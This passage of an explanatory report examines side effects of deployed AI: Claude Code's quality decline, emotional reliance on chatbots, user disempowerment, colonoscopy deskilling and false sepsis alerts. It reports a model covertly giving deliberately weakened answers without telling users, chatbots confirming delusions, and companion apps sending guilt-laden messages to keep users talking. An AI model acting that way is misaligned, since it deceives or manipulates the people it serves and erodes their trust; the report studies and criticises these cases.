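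Many of the people who reported the problem felt that nobody had believed them. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company at first implied nothing was wrong, and quotes customers who felt "gaslit" or had cancelled. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That is far larger than anything Anthropic reported, and it is hard to judge without knowing how the team measured it. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a warning during an incident, and that an explanation weeks later cannot replace it. This seems right even when the company doesn't yet know the cause, because a notice that some users are reporting worse results would at least have stopped people from blaming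 themselves.

### The suspicion that it was deliberate

Many users believed that Anthropic was making Claude worse on purpose to save computing power, and some called it "AI shrinkflation". The company denied this in 2025, writing, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It issued similar denials in 2026.

The suspicion had some basis. Demand for Claude was growing very fast, Anthropic had had outages and tightened its limits at peak hours, and it told Nolan that its infrastructure "has been stretched". The three changes of 2026 were all meant to reduce delays or the number of tokens, which also tends to reduce the company's costs. InfoQ quoted a commenter who suspected that faster replies were a convenient excuse for making idle sessions cheaper. The postmortem partly supports this, since its summary gives speed as the reason but a later passage gives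 the cost to users of resuming a session.

But the faults are poor evidence of a plan to save money. The caching bug made Anthropic reprocess text it could have taken from its cache, and the fault that put Thai characters in English answers saved nothing. The lower effort setting is the only one of the six changes in which the company knowingly accepted a loss of quality. It announced that change in the program and in its list of changes, though some users thought the announcement was too easy to miss. So the critics were right that Claude had become worse and that the pursuit of efficiency had led to it, but nothing public shows that Anthropic wanted the larger losses that followed. Outsiders cannot settle whether it did, because they cannot see the servers or the internal discussions.

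A later episode complicates the denials. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden restrictions on requests about advanced AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model would give users who made such requests deliberately weakened answers without telling them. The company had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document. A day after the release, following an outcry, it apologised and made the restrictions visible.

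Anthropic intended these restrictions, so they were not a side effect. It imposed them for safety, which does not contradict what it had said about demand. They are harder to reconcile with the broader claim in the April postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models". The restrictions affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. If they had doubled the thumbs-down rate in that traffic, the overall rate would have risen by 0.0006 percentage points. Critics found the restrictions by reading the document, and probably no one would have found them from the ratings.

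### Whether the promises of 2025 would have caught the faults of 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints. These measures suited those faults. For example, a continuous check on each group of servers would probably have caught the misrouted requests.

These measures suited the faults of 2026 less well. Better detection would not have prevented the lower effort setting, because Anthropic's tests had already shown a small loss and the company wrongly decided that customers would accept it. Checks on the servers would have missed the caching bug, which was in Claude Code, unless they ran through the product itself and included a session left idle for an hour. More sensitive evaluations should have caught the effect of the length limit. A broader evaluation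 did reveal the drop once somebody ran it, but Anthropic had relied on a narrower set before release. The company seems to have thought of sensitive evaluations as a safeguard for infrastructure and not for a line of text in a prompt.

In April 2026 Anthropic promised further precautions. It would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and test the effect of each line. Any change that might reduce intelligence would also go through a waiting period and a gradual rollout. More staff would use exactly the version that customers have, and the company would improve its automated code review tool. When engineers gave this tool the faulty caching code and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.

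These measures suit the length limit best. They might still miss another caching bug, because the change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the first one in most command-line sessions of the public version too. A gradual rollout would help only if the company compared long-idle sessions separately, since averaging over all sessions dilutes the effect, as it did with the misrouted requests. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ says that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after the announced repair. He reports better results with a workaround, but it changed several things at once and nobody seems to have tested it independently.

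Anthropic does not appear to have published another postmortem about answer quality since April 2026. A notice with a similar name, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), concerns requests that failed with an error message. Anthropic announced the problem at 10:34 on 27 November and deployed a fix by 10:40. A computer can count such errors immediately, but the misrouted requests of 2025 all returned answers, and the misrouting took a month to fix.

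## Emotional reliance on chatbots

Some people come to depend on a chatbot for comfort or company. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls this emotional reliance, and describes the worrying form as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Emotional reliance is a side effect because the chatbot is usually working as its makers intended, answering patiently and kindly at any hour.

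Programmers complained when Claude gave them worse code, but people who rely on a chatbot for comfort may be happy with it and protest only when the company takes the model away, as some users of GPT-4o did. Reliance also builds over weeks, so each reply can look fine on its own. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's chats with AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner), participants typically expressed dependence after confiding a problem and receiving support. One told the chatbot, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". A tester who saw only the supportive replies would probably have approved of them.

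### A trial in which everyone had a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week randomised trial, run by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Each participant used one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and had one of three types of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). The researchers measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that looks compulsive or unhealthy.

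The study detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed between conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, also tended to be more dependent on it.

A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out a small one. If the three modes had equal numbers, each had 327 people, and a simple comparison of two modes would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. A large difference between text and voice is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations.

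*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper that summarised the trial earlier, reported better well-being among voice users after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. But participants decided how long to talk after the researchers had assigned them a mode. If an engaging voice keeps people talking, and long conversations make them lonelier, then controlling for time removes part of the voice's harm from the estimate. Comparing the groups as assigned avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no significant difference.

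The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. If average loneliness fell over the four weeks, the chatbot might have helped, but participants might also have volunteered at a lonely time and recovered anyway, or felt better because somebody regularly asked how they were. If loneliness didn't change, the chatbot might still have prevented a rise.

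### Which comes first

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes has at least three possible explanations. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both.

Studies that question the same people repeatedly can at least show which changes came first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes one in which 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots for social purposes at any given time. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who increased their use then tended to feel even more isolated. The researchers also asked about breakups, relocations and other major events to control for them. The results suggest that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, although a cause the researchers didn't ask about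 could produce the same pattern.

*Living with AI Companions* (September 2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and that less contact with other people accounted for the link.

Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which adjusts the results for how likely each kind of person was to return. It depends on assumptions about the missing people that nobody can fully check. Of those who returned, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether within a year, which is a reason for caution when comparing companions to an addictive drug. The researchers counted these people's use as zero, and the results were consistent when they left them out.

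### Evidence that chatbots help

*CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on how chatbots respond to very dependent users, cites studies by Garofalo and Vecchione and by Martin and colleagues in which using a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. It also cites several studies that link companion chatbots to greater loneliness on average.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a lasting reduction in distress after a single session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Of the participants who talked to it, 61.7% reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of a control group who only answered a survey. They were also more willing to recommend it, scoring 7.9 out of 10 compared with 5.8. The fall in distress is more important than the recommendation scores, since people also rate flattery highly. The participants found the chatbot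 more trustworthy and more human than the control group found the app it used. Fang and colleagues linked trust in a chatbot to dependence on it, so the qualities that make a chatbot helpful may also make it harder to give up, but one session is too short to show whether they do.

In another trial, half of the participants chatted daily with a companion chatbot for 21 days, while the other half had no chatbot and played word games. The trial had 183 participants, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a follow-up four weeks after the trial. In the chatbot group, 14 of 65 people (22%) had continued chatting after the trial ended, but only six were still doing so at the follow-up. In the word-game group, 40 of 65 (62%)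 had continued playing.

This is good evidence that the companion was not habit-forming for the average participant, but much weaker evidence about unusually susceptible people. If one person in 500 becomes seriously dependent, a group of 65 has only a 12% chance of including at least one such person. The researchers also chose who got the chatbot, whereas outside a trial the people who seek out a companion may be those most likely to become attached to it.

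Companies can also encourage attachment deliberately. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. These messages significantly increased engagement. If a company uses them to keep people talking, the resulting reliance is hard to call a side effect, because it is close to what the company wanted.

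### Counting signs of reliance in ChatGPT

A company can examine the conversations of millions of people, far more than the hundreds followed in trials. For the companion study, Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. They used 25 classifiers, each a prompt containing one question about a conversation for a language model to answer. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If any of these flags a conversation, narrower classifiers check for specific details, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey".

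The researchers compared two groups of users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with the model. The "power users" had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the control users were a random sample. Emotional signs were more common among the power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of them. Most users in the sample talked to ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way.

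A survey with 4,076 responses showed smaller differences. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group found it more comfortable than talking face to face. The survey may have missed many of the most attached users, because people could ignore it and it appeared only on the website, while the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

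In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people.

That number is very uncertain because, as with rare overconfident replies, false alarms can outnumber true cases. Suppose 400,000 people are over-attached, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags 360,000 people correctly and about 800,000 by mistake, nearly 1.2 million in total. But if it flags nobody by mistake and misses half of the real cases, the same 1.2 million flags would mean that 2.4 million people are over-attached. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates "may change materially". It doesn't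 publish the classifier's error rates, so outsiders can't narrow the range.

A weekly share also doesn't show how long the attachment lasts. The same 1.2 million people might show signs of it every week, which would be worse for each of them. Or different people might show signs for a couple of weeks and then recover, in which case many more people would be affected over a year. Phang and colleagues could follow individual users over time because they linked the classifications to account identifiers, but OpenAI's estimate for all users doesn't track individuals this way.

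OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies about emotional reliance by roughly 80% in real traffic. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable replies. The two figures have different baselines, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time when they judged replies on mental health topics. Both figures describe what ChatGPT writes, and OpenAI's post gives no data on whether its users then spend more time with their friends.

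### How Clio summarises conversations

A classifier can only count what somebody has thought of asking about. Anthropic's Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", groups conversations by what they have in common, so it can also reveal patterns that nobody defined in advance. Anthropic introduced it in *Clio* (2024), and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, sets out its stages:

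1. A language model goes through each conversation and writes a short note on a chosen aspect, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts the notes into lists of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. A language model writes a summary of each cluster.
4. Clio discards clusters that come from too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
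5. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1, for a summary that contains details such as names, to 5, for one that contains only general information.

Clio can also arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from broad topics to narrower ones. Anthropic acknowledges that personal details could get past several stages of privacy protection at once.

The fourth stage protects privacy but can remove rare patterns. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, a pattern that occurs once in 50,000 appears about 30 times, so a minimum of 50 conversations would remove it. This hardly matters for a nuisance such as a verbal tic, but 30 replies that worsen someone's crisis could be the most important finding in the sample.

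### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It is the largest published use of this approach to study harm to users' judgment.

The study counted people as disempowered if their beliefs were inaccurate, or if their value judgments or actions did not reflect their own values. Losing a skill was not enough by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars would not count as disempowered.

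The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have such an effect. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers then used Clio's method to cluster and summarise what had happened in them.

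| Type | What happens in the conversation | Severe potential | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

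The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. It probably underestimates actual harm, because the researchers could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Some users, for example, sent romantic messages that Claude had written and came back to say that the words had not felt like their own. The researchers calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

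Sharma and colleagues treated attachment and dependence as factors that might make disempowerment more likely, and found that both were associated with higher rates of it. They analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence, including some in which users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of these conversations, the user seemed to have no working support from other people. They examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether anyone became more dependent over time.

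The rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company that tracked only the overall rate could therefore see it fall just because more programmers had signed up.

The ratings are also less exact than their decimal places suggest. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were reportedly within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. Opus 4.5 was also rating conversations with other Claude models, and it may share some of their blind spots.

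The study also used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgment, which they often regretted openly, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. As with the flattering GPT-4o update, users don't give low ratings for harm they haven't noticed.

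In these rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Claude may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to confide in it. Better models may also have changed the sample, since users who get fewer wrong answers have less reason to leave feedback about them, which leaves personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

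### Mild on average, grave for a few

A chatbot can be harmless or even beneficial on average while seriously harming a few users. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot, and 9,980 of them gain one point on a 100-point scale of well-being while the other 20 lose 50 points. The average rises by 0.9 points. A trial with 981 participants would include about two of the 20 and would have a 14% chance of including none. Even with two, the researchers could hardly distinguish them from people whose lives had got worse for other reasons. The trial by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI therefore provides little evidence about how bad the worst cases are.

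OpenAI also estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many people in such a crisis would have been in it anyway, and some may have got useful help, so these figures aren't evidence that ChatGPT harmed anyone. But with this many vulnerable users, even a small fault in the chatbot's replies could reach a large number of them.

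Some families and users blame the chatbot. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* mentions that a court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Lawsuits contain allegations and can't establish how common the alleged harm is, but they can reveal cases that a survey of average well-being would miss.

If the harm falls on a few people, a company can direct its remedy at them and keep the service running for everyone else. OpenAI has done some of this by sending sensitive conversations to safer models, giving more people access to crisis hotlines and suggesting breaks during long sessions. This works only if the company recognises who is at risk. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and it listed long conversations among the things it had to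 improve. People who rely on a chatbot emotionally are likely to have many long conversations.

Developers can test for part of the problem before release. *CoMPASS* tests models in long conversations with a simulated user who is cut off from other people and almost totally dependent on the chatbot. It uses such extreme behaviour because a chatbot should not encourage it even if companion chatbots are good for most people. OpenAI has also begun to simulate extended conversations about mental health. A milder attachment that grows over months is harder to simulate, and harder to judge because the same conversations may be helping someone through a bad year. OpenAI is working on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but it has so far limited that work to self-harm and harm to others.

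## Colonoscopy assistance, sepsis alerts and the clinicians who use them

Doctors and nurses can also come to rely too much on an AI system, or learn to ignore it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from Poland, where doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI after their clinics introduced it than before. Most sepsis alerts in US hospitals are false, and each one takes up a clinician's attention.

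### Detection with the tool switched off

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. A higher ADR is associated with better cancer prevention. Computer-aided detection tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination, and in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials they raised the ADR by 8.1 percentage points.

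Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors who regularly use AI in colonoscopy perform without it. Four Polish centres installed an AI tool between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a trial, and the equipment then switched it on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months afterwards. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) after it, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

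An ordinary trial of the tool would have missed this decline. Such a trial compares examinations with the tool on and off, usually over the same months. In Poland, that comparison shows that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734) with AI and 22.4% without it. This suggests that the tool helps, although a difference of this size could easily be chance. The trial would not include examinations from before the tool arrived, when the same doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. If doctors get worse at working without AI, the comparison group does worse and the tool looks better. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has exaggerated the benefit in earlier trials.

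Complaints would not have revealed the decline either, because neither the patient nor the doctor knows when the doctor has overlooked an adenoma. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the results surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study and suspects that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. Doctors may search less actively when they expect the software to point things out. In an earlier experiment that Romańczyk's team cites, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI.

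### A busier winter

Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warning against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. After AI was introduced, whether a patient had it depended on the date of the colonoscopy, but nobody randomised patients between the earlier and later periods. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore have affected the result.

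The centres' workload rose by 74%, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The researchers acknowledge that the workload may have distorted the result, and they cannot rule this out.

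The objection that the patients were different is easier to answer. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the ADR, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. The adjustment can't account for every difference between the patients, since the centres had no recorded reason for 37% of the examinations.

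Detection with AI switched on was lower than expected. If the tool had added about 8 points, as in the trials, and the doctors' own performance had not changed, their detection rate on AI days should have been about 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than before they had the tool. Perhaps they had become less attentive on all days and the tool made up for only part of the loss. But a heavier workload would also have lowered detection on all days, and the study cannot show which explanation is correct.

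Another objection is that the study included only 19 doctors, all of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers argue that doctors with so much experience are unlikely to change much within a few months for other reasons. That makes a gradual drift in skill less plausible, but it doesn't address the small sample. About two thirds of the decline came from the five women, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. The decline was also steepest at the centres with the highest initial rates. This could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high rate in autumn is followed by an average one in winter, regardless of the equipment used.

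There was no sign that the doctors were missing more of the most dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be reassuring, but they suggest that the loss, if real, is mostly in lesions that pose less immediate danger.

Some doctors think a loss of unaided skill may be acceptable. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can attend to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the tool is absent or misleading. This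 is a good argument if patients do at least as well with the tool as they did before it, but the Polish figure for AI days gives some reason to doubt that they do. In their reply to this letter and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

### Contrary findings from Norway, Japan and the United States

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had a detection tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

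| Endoscopists | Before | With the tool | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but their rate afterwards was about the same as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly in any phase.

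Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A habit of waiting for the software might fade once it is gone, so both results could be right. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the tool and may never have paid it enough attention to become dependent on it. Their result is also less precise than 5,013 colonoscopies might suggest, because the 95% confidence interval for this group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it could not have detected a decline in finding the smallest ones.

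A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with a high adenoma detection rate kept improving in examinations without AI, while those who started with a low one showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls it reassuring but notes that it was done at a single centre by a team that included developers of the tool. The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. This is wrong, because the Polish study had no inexperienced endoscopists. Doctors can improve through practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group urges caution because the studies of lost skill differ too much in their methods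 to settle the question.

The largest recent trial, reported by Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, randomised whole hospitals of the US Veterans Health Administration. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that 42 facilities received detection devices and 97 served as controls, with more than 334,000 colonoscopies in all. The devices raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) for endoscopists at every skill level. Doctors at the control hospitals had no device to grow dependent on, so lost skill in the comparison group can't explain the benefit. The result makes it less likely that such tools generally leave patients worse off, but it doesn't show how doctors at the equipped facilities would perform if the devices failed.

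The evidence that clinicians lose skill when they use AI is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. The benefit for patients is also uncertain. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the additional adenomas found with AI are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that the tools reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it.

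### Eight patients to check for each case of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. More than half of US hospitals use it, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

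Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested the model on 38,455 of their patients' hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). At the standard threshold, the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had or developed the condition (its positive predictive value). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites the same two figures for admitted patients.

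In 1,000 hospital stays, these rates mean about 70 cases of sepsis, of which the model flags 23 and misses 47. It raises alerts for about 190 patients in total, or nearly one in five, so staff have to check about eight flagged patients to find one true case.

Wong and colleagues measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. AUC, a common measure of a model's performance, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

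Part of the gap comes from Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a member of the team as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan researchers also left out scores the model produced after a clinician had already intervened. The exclusion matters because the model uses medication data. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order is itself a sign of sepsis, so a model that learns from it can look accurate without giving the doctor new information.

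### What a false alert costs

Checking a false alert can take several people away from their work. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a children's health system in which an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", a meeting about the patient. If staff make eight such checks for each true case and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take 80 minutes per true case, during which other patients wait.

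Staff who get frequent false alerts also learn to ignore true ones. If the staff at a hospital like Michigan's ignored half of all alerts, true and false alike, the share of sepsis cases they caught through the model would fall from 33% to about 17%, but a test of the model's accuracy would give the same result as before.

Nurses noticed the burden of alerts before the validation study appeared. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The pandemic may have caused a distribution shift that made the model less accurate. But the study adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources, and many patients were in fact deteriorating during the first wave.

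Epic could not have measured this burden from its own tests alone, because it depends on each hospital's patients and staff. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 7% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, 38% of the flagged patients are true cases, but if only 2% have it, 14% are. The real model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate also vary between hospitals. Malcom reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, perhaps because such patients often have abnormal test results for reasons other than sepsis.

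### The second version

Epic has since revised the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 inpatient encounters at four US health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, far above Michigan's 0.63. The study still found a low positive predictive value, a high alert burden and large differences between institutions. It recommends validating the model locally and silencing some alerts.

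*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* helps explain how a model can score well and still burden staff with false alerts. Version 2 recalculates a patient's risk repeatedly. When the researchers judged it once per hospital stay, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they judged each prediction separately, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-stay results show how well the model picks out patients who will develop sepsis at some point, but the per-prediction results are closer to a nurse's experience because nurses have to respond to individual alerts. A hospital can reduce the difference by silencing repeat alerts for a patient whom staff have just checked, at the risk of missing a later deterioration.

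External validations remain rare for such a widely used product. The same study found only three earlier ones of version 2. According to TechTarget, a review by Northwell Health, a New York health system, found 22 external validation studies of Epic's prediction tools, including those for sepsis, intensive care and readmission. The studies covered 34 sites, although Epic had 42% of the US acute-care market in 2024.

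### Measuring the clinicians and measuring the model

A before-and-after comparison alone can show that people's performance changed when a tool arrived, but not that the tool caused the change. A control group would help. If, for example, ADR at similar Polish clinics without AI had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same winter, about half of the six-point decline would probably have had some other cause. Budzyń and colleagues suggest a randomised crossover trial, in which doctors work with and without AI for separate periods in random order. The periods would have to be far enough apart for habits to fade, and nobody yet knows how long that takes.

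The comparison also depends on data that most workplaces lack. The Polish centres could calculate the ADR for the months before AI because endoscopy reports recorded what the doctors had found, and for the months afterwards because the tool was off on some days during the trial. A clinic that always leaves its tool on cannot measure how well its doctors perform without it.

Even with days set aside for working without AI, a clinic can't easily monitor individual doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% at the 5% significance level, it needs about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the doctor began using AI and another 820 from after. A doctor who does 100 a year without AI would take more than eight years to do the second 820. Clinics would have to pool their doctors' results, and could then miss a steep decline in one doctor. Van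 de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI as separate indicators and schedule regular practice with the system off. The practice seems worthwhile even before it is known whether skills decline, because it also prepares staff for equipment failures.

Validation on local patients measures how accurate a model is in a particular hospital. It needs no experiment, because researchers can compare past scores with what happened to the patients, and with 38,455 hospital stays they can estimate the rates precisely. But the result depends on how they define the condition, as the dispute between Michigan and Epic shows, and it can go out of date when the patients or the software change.

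Accuracy is also weak evidence of whether the alerts help patients. If an early alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, it may be recorded as a false alarm. A correct alert that nurses ignore counts as a success for the model but doesn't help the patient. To measure the alerts' effect, a hospital could show them on randomly chosen wards, run the model silently on the others, and compare how quickly patients were treated and what proportion died.

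## Replaying real conversations to forecast a model's behaviour

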